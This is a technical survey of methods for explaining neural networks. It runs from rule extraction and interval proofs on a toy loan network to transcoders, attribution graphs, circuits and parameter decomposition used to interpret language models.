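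These proofs compare the automaton with the algorithm, not with the network. To extend them to the network, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that no further input will produce a hidden state that contradicts the extracted automaton. Their evidence for this is empirical. In one example, the automaton stopped changing after 23 sampled runs. They also prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of such grid-based automata, a length beyond which testing is unnecessary, and they construct faulty automata that are correct on all sums of the training length but stop too early on longer ones.

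*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) includes the network in its proof. For each case in the extracted program, it computes intervals that are certain to contain the network's internal values at every step. The extraction succeeds only if these intervals determine the network's answer in every case.

The method can also cover any finite number of input objects when the network caps their combined effect. If each relevant object contributes at least 0.1 and the cap is 1, ten objects are enough to reach the cap, and any more change nothing. The program then needs to handle only the counts from zero to nine and a single case for ten or more. A separate check compares the extracted program with the intended one and ends in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they don't cover rounding.

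## Exact statements about part of a network's behaviour

A description can be exact without covering all of a network's behaviour. For example, the loan rule "if x1 is at least 0.75, accept" is sound when we apply it only to applicants who meet its condition, because the network accepts all of them. The rule covers 80% of the network's acceptances. The disagreements counted earlier arose only because we also used the rule to refuse everyone else.

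"If x1 is below 0.5, refuse" is also sound, and covers about 73% of refusals. Together the two rules determine the decision for 75% of the square. They give no answer for an applicant with x1 between 0.5 and 0.75, which is less convenient than an approximate answer but can't mislead anyone. Coverage, like fidelity, depends on the mix of applicants, but both rules are sound for any applicant, so a lender with an unusual mix can still rely on them.

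### Proving a rule with intervals

Validity interval analysis, from Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), proves rules of this kind without needing hidden units that mean anything on their own. It gives every unit an interval that must contain the unit's value. To prove that the network accepts every input in some box, the method assumes that the network refuses one of them and looks for a contradiction. It alternates between two steps:

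1. Going forward, it works out the lowest and highest values each unit can take, given the intervals in the layer before.
2. Going backward, it removes values from the earlier layer that don't fit the intervals in the later one.

Both steps use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Thrun's units were logistic, but the same steps work for the loan network.

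Take the rule "if x1 is at least 0.8, accept". If the network refused such an applicant, the two hidden values would add up to less than 0.5. The intervals then shrink as follows:

| Round | Range of x2 | Each hidden value is at least | Each hidden value is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | above 0.5 and below 0.5 | | |

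In round 1 neither hidden value can be negative, so each must be below 0.5. Since x1 − x2 is below 0.5, x2 must be above 0.3, and since x1 + x2 − 1 is below 0.5, x2 must be below 0.7. This narrower range raises the minimum of both hidden values, which lowers their maximum and narrows the range of x2 again. By round 4 no value of x2 is left, so no such applicant exists and the rule holds.

When no contradiction appears, the rule may still be true. With a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.8, the intervals stop narrowing once x2 lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Each hidden value could then be close to 0. They can't both be close to 0 for the same applicant, but separate intervals don't record that. Thrun lists this failure to prove some true rules as a limitation, along with the time needed to solve so many linear programs.

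Thrun finds rules by starting from a single input and widening the box around it for as long as the proof succeeds. He tried this on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from the angles of its five joints. A position is safe if the arm stays clear of the table. One rule, that a position is safe if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, covers 17.1% of all positions. Most rules cover far less. On average, 10 rules covered 30.2% of positions, 1,000 rules covered 61.6% and 10,000 covered 84.4%. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules were enough for more than half, which doesn't fit these figures.) The border between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite number of boxes would cover everything. Thrun suspected that complex networks may be "their own best description".

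When inputs are yes-or-no, sound rules can sometimes describe all of a network's behaviour with a reasonable amount of computation. D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) proved in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* that their method always gives sound rules, and that the rules are also complete for a restricted class of networks they call regular. The method orders the possible inputs so that it can skip some tests. In Craven and Shavlik's five-input network, for example, the unit fires when x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. Switching on x3 can only raise the sum, so the method doesn't need to test that case. For other networks, the method extracts rules from regular parts and combines them. The combined rules are still sound but may be incomplete.

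### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation applies the same idea to a single decision. It is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. If any value is dropped from the set, the decision is no longer guaranteed.

For the loan applicant with x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.5, x1 alone is an explanation, because the score is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.3 for every value of x2. For the applicant with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.95, the score is 0.05 and the network accepts. It would refuse if either x2 fell to 0.5 or x1 fell to 0, so the explanation needs both values and is no shorter than the application itself.

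One decision can have several explanations. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives the example of a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. It uses boosted trees, so several small decision trees produce scores and the model picks the class with the highest score. Each class has one tree with a single test, which for reptiles is whether the animal is venomous.

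The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. One explanation is that it has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs. Venom isn't included because those six facts guarantee the classification whether or not the animal is venomous. Replacing the tail with venom gives another explanation of the same length, so either fact can be dropped, but not both. A fact missing from one explanation can therefore still matter to the classification.

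An explanation that can't be shortened by dropping a value is called minimal, and one with the fewest values is called minimum. The viper's two explanations have equal length, but a minimal explanation can be much longer than a minimum one. Finding a minimum explanation is believed to be harder.

### What solvers can handle

The basic way to find a minimal explanation is to start with all the inputs fixed and try to free them:

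1. Free one input and have a solver search for values of the free inputs that change the decision.
2. If the solver proves that there are none, leave the input free. Otherwise, fix it again.
3. Repeat for every other input.

An image with 784 pixels takes 784 searches, and each one is a case of the rule-checking problem that Wurm proved co-NP-complete. To make the searches manageable, researchers usually limit how far the free inputs can move. This changes the explanation, as the applicant with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.95 shows:

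| Free inputs can move by up to | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| Any amount | x1 and x2 together |
| 0.04 | x1 alone, or x2 alone |
| 0.02 | The empty set |

The score is 0.05, and near this applicant, lowering either input lowers the score by the same amount. A drop of 0.04 in one input therefore leaves the decision unchanged, but the same drop in both reverses it. If each input can move by only 0.02, the network accepts even if neither is fixed. The explanations get shorter down the table because the guarantee gets weaker, so their sizes are comparable only when the permitted changes are the same.

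*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to free many pixels at once. It bounds how much each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead, and frees pixels as long as their bounds add up to less than that lead. The bounds may overestimate the reduction, so the resulting explanation is sound but may contain unnecessary pixels. For a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, the explanations averaged 322 pixels and took 7.4 seconds. VeriX+, an earlier method with an exact solver, averaged 338 pixels and took 185 seconds. On a fully connected network for the same signs, VeriX+ gave shorter explanations, at 313 pixels against 333. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, but did not prove that they were minimal.

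In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested networks with between 20 and 230,000 ReLU units. On the largest, the standard procedure took about four hours per handwritten digit and kept an average of 452 of the 784 pixels. It kept each of these pixels because the solver's search ran past its 60-second limit, not because the solver had shown that the pixel mattered.

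They therefore propose sorting pixels into those the solver has proved unnecessary, those for which it has found a change of decision, and those it couldn't resolve. Later searches can also vary the unresolved pixels, which makes a change of decision easier to find. With this procedure, the explanations contained an average of 457 pixels, of which 207 led to a change of decision and 249 stayed unresolved, and the average time fell to 74 minutes. These averages come from only three images, but they give an idea of the limit. The guarantee held for a network of this size, but proving minimality already took too much computation.

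Rules that only fix individual inputs are also limited in what they can express. For the applicant with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.95, "x1 + x2 is at least 1.5" would be far more informative than two exact values. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) derive conditions of this kind from the solver's proof that no other decision is possible. For deeper networks, they fix some hidden units as on or off, matching their state for the given input. This speeds up the search, but the resulting condition may cover fewer inputs. They acknowledge that the explanations "remain large and complex", so a person needs a picture or a simplified version, and the guarantee may not hold for the simplified version.

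### Checking LIME, Anchors and SHAP

A solver can also test an explanation from an approximate method. It fixes only the inputs the explanation names and searches for a case with a different decision. Ignatiev and colleagues tested explanations from LIME and Anchors this way. Anchors, a later method from LIME's creators, looks for a short rule under which the decision very probably stays the same. It explained the model's classification of the pit viper by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad has none of these either, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

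The full experiment used boosted trees rather than neural networks, with 50 trees per class and up to three tests in a row in each tree. Ignatiev, in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, later added figures for SHAP. The table shows how many explanations had at least one counterexample, and how many features an explanation used on average:

| Data | LIME wrong | Anchors wrong | SHAP wrong | Features used by Anchors | Features in a minimal exact explanation |
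|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% | 2.8 of 12 | 4.2 |
| Online loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 1.3 of 9 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% | 3.3 of 15 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% | 2.2 of 11 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% | 2.2 of 21 | 9.0 |

Anchors did well only on the online loans data, where exact explanations are hardly longer than the ones it gives. On the German credit data, its explanations used about two features, while an explanation guaranteed to be correct needed nine. Repairing a wrong explanation with the solver took between 0.1 and 8.3 seconds on average, so saving time is a poor reason to accept a wrong explanation for models of this size.

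The test is harsh, though, because a single counterexample is enough to fail an explanation, even if it describes a person who couldn't exist. LIME and SHAP produce weights, not guarantees, and the researchers had to turn LIME's weights into a set of features by telling it how many to choose. Anchors is designed to find rules with high precision, which *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, defines as the expected share of matching inputs that get the same decision. A rule with 99% precision meets this goal but still fails the test.

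In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how often these rules fail on neural networks. Their networks were binarized, with weights and activations of −1 or 1, so they could translate each network and rule into a logical formula. A program then estimated what share of the inputs matching a rule get the same decision. Anchors had reported a precision of about 99%, but the estimated precision was lower by an average of 13 percentage points for online loans, 25 for reoffending and 34 for income.

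Counting only inputs that shared at least half of their remaining features with the original narrowed the gaps to 8, 21 and 20 points. The choice of distribution may explain part of these gaps, because the count weights every combination of values equally, while Anchors uses its own samples. Even so, a reported 99% can't be taken as the precision over all inputs.

Ruling out impossible inputs helps the approximate methods too. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) did this using patterns found in the data, and the share of correct explanations was typically above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. The models differed from those used in 2019, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the earlier failures probably involved inputs that would never occur in practice.

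### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a different kind of partial statement, a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out the algorithm inside a trained network from its weights. Gross and colleagues use what they learn about the algorithm to shorten the proof.

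Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This proves each model's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, but the length of the proof grows exponentially with the length of the input, so the method is impractical for longer inputs.

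Studying the weights revealed a simple algorithm in which the network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so a number that is three less than the largest gets about a fortieth as much attention as the largest.

Each shorter proof has two parts. A theorem establishes that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy, and a record shows the result of that calculation for one particular network. The number of arithmetic operations serves as the length of the proof:

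| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof tests only simple sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. It covers a mixed sequence such as 50, 20, 31, 40 through related simple ones, such as 50, 20, 20, 40 and 50, 31, 31, 40. The network must be right on the mixed sequence if it is right on all the related simple ones. If it is wrong on any of them, the proof counts the mixed sequence as an error even if the network gets it right, so the proved accuracy is lower than the real one.

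The sub-cubic proofs save more work by finding the worst case for different parts of the calculation separately, but the sum of these worst cases can be far below the true minimum. Suppose two parts depend on the same number y. For some values of y the first contributes 0 and the second 10, and for the rest the reverse. The total is always 10, but the separate minimums add up to 0 because they use different values of y. The averaging step moves whatever depends mainly on y into one part before the minimums are taken. It works here because the researchers already knew which parts of the network barely vary, and it doubled the proved accuracy.

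Simplifications closer to the network also tended to give higher bounds for the same length of proof. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using the bound to grade an explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science and find compact proofs promising, though Jaburi had helped with one of the 2024 proofs. They point to two published explanations of the same model that seemed valid but contradict each other. Turning both into proofs would give researchers a better reason than plausibility to prefer one.

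### Errors that nobody can explain

Compact proofs are hard to scale up because errors accumulate. In these transformers, a single matrix determines how much attention each number gets, and one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of it, with a component about 600 times as large as the next. Replacing the matrix with that component introduces little error. But the matrix is the product of four others, and simplifying each of those separately takes less computation but leaves a small error in each.

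In the real network these errors hardly reinforce one another. Nobody knows a short reason why, so a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude above the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound worthless. The same problem arose in the earlier example of a deep ReLU network, and it would affect any attempt to certify a replacement model for part of a language model.

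Gross and colleagues repeated their method on 604 more transformers that varied in how many numbers they read, but all had one attention layer and performed a toy task. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why the leftover errors stay small. If they are right, more interpretability research wouldn't solve this problem. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of bounding the worst one, which might work for larger models but would no longer give a proof.

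## Approximate stand-ins for parts of language models

Exact translation and proof have so far worked only for small networks and simple tasks. To study a large language model, researchers often train a second, more readable network to imitate part of it, then interpret the second network.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, processes each token separately:

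H′ = H + Attention(H)

new H = H′ + MLP(H′)

As in other networks, each unit inside an MLP contributes to many features, which makes the units hard to interpret. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. For example, one number h can hold two features if h = f1 − f2 and both features are usually zero. ReLU(h) then recovers f1, and ReLU(−h) recovers f2. If f1 = 0.8 and f2 = 0, the readings are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If f1 = 0.8 and f2 = 0.5, the readings are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong, but the two features are rarely nonzero at the same time.

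### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by rewriting a list of activations h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as

SAE(h) = W_dec·φ(W_enc·h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

The function φ is a ReLU or something similar, and each of its outputs is the strength of one feature. Training minimises the difference between SAE(h) and h and penalises having many features active at once. A transcoder has the same form but a different target:

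TC(h′) = W_dec·φ(W_enc·h′ + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h′)

A sparse autoencoder approximates a language model's state at one point. A transcoder approximates a step of the model's computation, so only the transcoder can replace an MLP.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a_1, a_2 and so on are the feature strengths at each layer, the approximate MLP output at layer n is

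ŷ_n = W(1→n)·a_1 + W(2→n)·a_2 + … + W(n→n)·a_n

Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. Their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

This training doesn't reward features for being understandable. People or language models label the features afterwards based on the texts that activate them most strongly, which adds another approximation. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for two-digit addition by running every possible sum, and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled one feature as being for any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

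### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Replacing every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's output gives a complete replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases but also all the original's mistakes.

A match half the time is too low for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt:

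1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the numbers it divides by when it normalises its activations.
2. Hold these recorded values constant in the replacement model.
3. At each token and layer, calculate the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's, and add it as a constant.

The corrected version gives exactly the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it. The corrections also guarantee the match however inaccurate the transcoder is. Even if the transcoder always output zero, the corrected version would match just as well, because the corrections would then contain the MLP's entire output.

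A correction can give a stand-in the right output while hiding the reason for the network's decision. The loan network adds two hidden values and subtracts 0.5 from the total. A stand-in with one feature, ReLU(2·x1 − 1), gives the right total when both hidden units are on or both are off, and it makes the same decisions as the rule "accept if x1 is at least 0.75". For the applicant with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0, the true total is 0.6, but the stand-in gives 0.2. Adding a correction of 0.4 produces the right score, 0.1, and the right decision, but two thirds of the total then comes from an unexplained constant. The network accepted this applicant because x2 was low, and the explanation doesn't include x2. If x2 rises to 0.5 and the correction stays at 0.4, the corrected stand-in still accepts the applicant, although the network refuses.

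An attribution graph displays the corrected model's calculation for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. An edge from one feature to another has the value

strength of the first feature × weight between the two

Because attention and normalisation are fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its input before φ. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

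Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so effects cannot be traced back past them. Two scores measure how much this matters. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit for each node whose inputs mostly come from features. One example graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, so about 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes. In another case, the model refused a harmful request written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph did not show what had triggered the refusal.

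*Circuit-Diff* (2026) tested an unchanged transcoder on an edited model. After an edit to a single fact, the median replacement score on prompts about that fact fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Error nodes accounted for what the transcoder could no longer represent. The corrected model's outputs match the edited model's by construction, so checking them would not have revealed this.

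*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that optimising the replacement score directly, instead of reconstruction error, gave unstable and noisy results.

Holding attention constant leaves a separate gap in the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened through attention. They say that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

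### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Circuits avoid reconstruction error because they keep some of the model's components and switch off the rest. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

Their main task uses sentences with two names, one of which appears twice. An example would be "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Anna". GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often use for such tests, chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. Zhang and colleagues compared a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand with circuits from three automated methods. This table gives the results under mean ablation, which replaces the outputs of everything outside the circuit with average values:

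| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The model makes so few mistakes that the hand-found circuit's overall fidelity is still about 98.8%. There are only two names to choose from, so whenever the circuit disagrees with one of the model's mistakes, it gives the right answer. Towell and Shavlik's 1993 rules had the same weakness.

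The rarity of mistakes only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less well than right answers. On a set of science questions, the model was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. On the name task, giving mistakes half the total weight during the search raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

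The model also tends to choose its wrong answers by a small margin, so a small disturbance can reverse them. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues compared wrong answers with right ones that the model had chosen by an equally small margin. In one test of Llama 3.1 on science questions, agreement was 80.0% on all right answers, 54.9% on wrong answers, and 46.7% on the small-margin right answers. The circuit in that test therefore did badly on small-margin answers whether they were right or wrong. On the name task, however, agreement was still lower on wrong answers than on the matched right ones for every circuit and type of ablation they reported.

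Some circuits had no gap even under mean ablation. In a task of completing a computer function's documentation, an EAP-IG circuit agreed with 65.6% of the model's right answers and 69.4% of its wrong ones under mean ablation. With replacement values taken from other prompts, both figures were 66.3%. A small gap does not always mean that a circuit matches the model well. The hand-found circuit for this task had a gap of 41 percentage points under mean ablation and 8 with values from other prompts, mainly because its agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

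Zhang and colleagues also repaired the circuit that had been found by hand for the name task. They restored attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, at 63 combinations of head and word position, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the model's 225 mistakes and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on its right answers. On the mistakes, similar random additions raised agreement to a median of 29.3%, and adding a constant preference for the repeated name raised it to 20.4%.

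Restoring the heads revealed that the object being given, which should be irrelevant, affected which name the model chose, an influence the original circuit had left out. For 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes, replacing the information these heads took from the object word with information from "snack" made the circuit choose the right name. An explanation that covered only the model's successes would have missed this influence. The repair needs examples of the model's mistakes to choose the heads, and Zhang and colleagues carried it out for only one circuit.

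### Bounds over a set of similar inputs

Test prompts can only sample a stand-in's errors. Ladner and Althoff instead prove a limit on the error over a whole set of activations. They call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the model at a layer if, for every activation in the set, no output coordinate differs by more than δ:

- for a sparse autoencoder, every coordinate of h − SAE(h) lies between −δ and δ
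- for a transcoder, every coordinate of MLP(h′) − TC(h′) lies between −δ and δ

For a transcoder, δ = 0 would mean functional equivalence on that set. They build a network that runs the MLP and the transcoder on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. A verification program then calculates a range that must contain the difference, much as Thrun's intervals did for small networks. This range gives an upper bound on the smallest valid δ. Searching for inputs with a large difference gives a lower bound.

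The sets represent rewordings that keep a sentence's meaning. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the program typically proved a δ below 1. This guarantee is loose, because rewording can change the model's own activations by about as much. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the stand-ins do get worse there, and the rise is not due only to the verifier's conservative estimates. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which approximate a computation instead of reconstructing their input.

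Retraining the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier's bounds as part of the training target reduced the certified δ by about 90% and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. But the verifier could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest after rewording.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the change in active features to GPT-2 itself. Even the mildest rewordings changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. An accurate stand-in for an unstable model must also be unstable, so a change in active features alone doesn't show that the stand-in is wrong.

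The guarantee is also narrower than a proof about the whole model. Verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through all the layers, so Ladner and Althoff build a separate set at each layer from observed activations. A rewording they didn't try could produce an activation outside the set. Combining the layers would also bring back the accumulating errors that made compact proofs hard to scale.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect reconstruction error to the model's final output. If changing an activation by one unit can change the output by at most L, then

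typical output error ≤ L × typical reconstruction error

With L = 50 and a reconstruction error of 0.1, the output could be wrong by up to 5. The bound is useful only if L is small, and it doesn't show whether the features match the model's own steps.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the model's weights instead of imitating its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts and a remainder:

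W = u1·v1ᵀ + u2·v2ᵀ + … + Δ

In each part, v determines what the part reads from its input and u determines where it writes the result. The loan network's first weight matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), splits into two such parts with no remainder. The first part reads x1 and adds it to the sums of both hidden units. The second reads x2, adds it to the first unit's sum and subtracts it from the second unit's. If an applicant has x2 = 0, the second part contributes nothing, so an explanation of the decision on that applicant can leave that part out.

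For a language model, a separate network learns to estimate how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down while requiring that the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, with little effect on the output. This is stricter than requiring only that they can all be removed at once. If one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 5, so both count as important. There are too many combinations to test, so training uses random removals and removals chosen to change the output as much as possible.

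Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 had some importance for any given token. To measure what a reduced version of the model loses, they ask how far through its training the original model was when it performed equally well:

| What remains of the model | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Pretraining compute recovered |
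|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With every part and the remainder included, the decomposition is an exact copy of the model. The short description, which uses about 205 parts per token, performs about as well as the original model did after less than an eighth of its training. Models improve slowly late in training, so even a small rise in loss greatly reduces the recovered compute.

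Removing the supposedly unimportant parts can also change the model's predictions a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to find the most damaging removals among these parts and measured the change in predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. They consider this too fragile. They don't aim for complete robustness, though, because an optimiser can exploit tiny effects in combinations that nobody would use in practice.

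Compared with transcoders, the method has several advantages:

- **Unexplained remainder.** The remainder Δ is the same for every input, whereas a transcoder's error nodes have to be recalculated for every prompt.
- **Attention.** The method also splits the attention weights, and it found parts that work across several attention heads. Standard attribution graphs hold attention constant.
- **Number of parts.** Larger transcoders tend to split a general feature into many narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000.

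Parameter decomposition also gave a lower prediction loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training target. Parameter decomposition did perform better when the test differed from the training target. Its biggest disadvantage is scale, since researchers have already applied transcoders to a commercial model. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs of how parts influence one another don't yet explain the nonlinear calculations in which those parts interact.

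### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

Two calculations can give the same outputs through different steps, as the two exact formulas for the loan network's score do, so no test of the outputs can show which one a network performs. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this applies to their transcoders, since even one with no error on its training data might have learned a different function. They hope that matching the activations at every layer makes this less likely than matching only the final output would. But the cross-layer design can also change the steps. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder moved all of them into the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it misdescribes the model if the model builds up the concept over several layers.

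Good scores can also come from features that have little to do with the model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that sparse autoencoders whose feature directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a language model turns an activation into a few English phrases, and another turns the phrases back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this reward favours phrases that identify an activation, whether or not they correctly describe what it does.

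Suppose an explanation mentions words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to recover the activation, in which case replacing that claim with a false one, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, might not lower the score much. The same argument applies to a transcoder that researchers judge only by its outputs.

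The evidence partly supports them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as evidence that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines individual claims and describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

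However, the method's developers found that removing true claims about the text harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. The reward is therefore weakly connected with truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims close to the text's topic also helped more than unrelated ones, and that the rate of invented claims didn't fall during training. The test also covered only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

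A better reward might help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) shows that the usual reward depends only on the average activation that an explanation implies. For example, an explanation implying that a value is equally likely to be −1 or 1 gets the same reward as one implying that it is 0, because the best single guess is 0 in both cases. The paper proposes a training method that accounts for the whole range of likely activations.

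The strongest reply to the general argument is to test explanations by intervening in the original model. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the original model answered "Sacramento". A false account of the intermediate step would probably have predicted the wrong effect.

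Such tests give an explanation only limited support. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of features together, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of removing the first. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

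Interventions can mislead in another way, because switching off part of a model changes what the remaining parts receive. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size, using a standard faithfulness score based on how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the model's. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method that produced the circuits, the circuit with the better score agreed less with the model's answers on new prompts. When the researchers selected 100 persistent cases and restored some of the original model's signals, the other circuit scored better in 96 of them.

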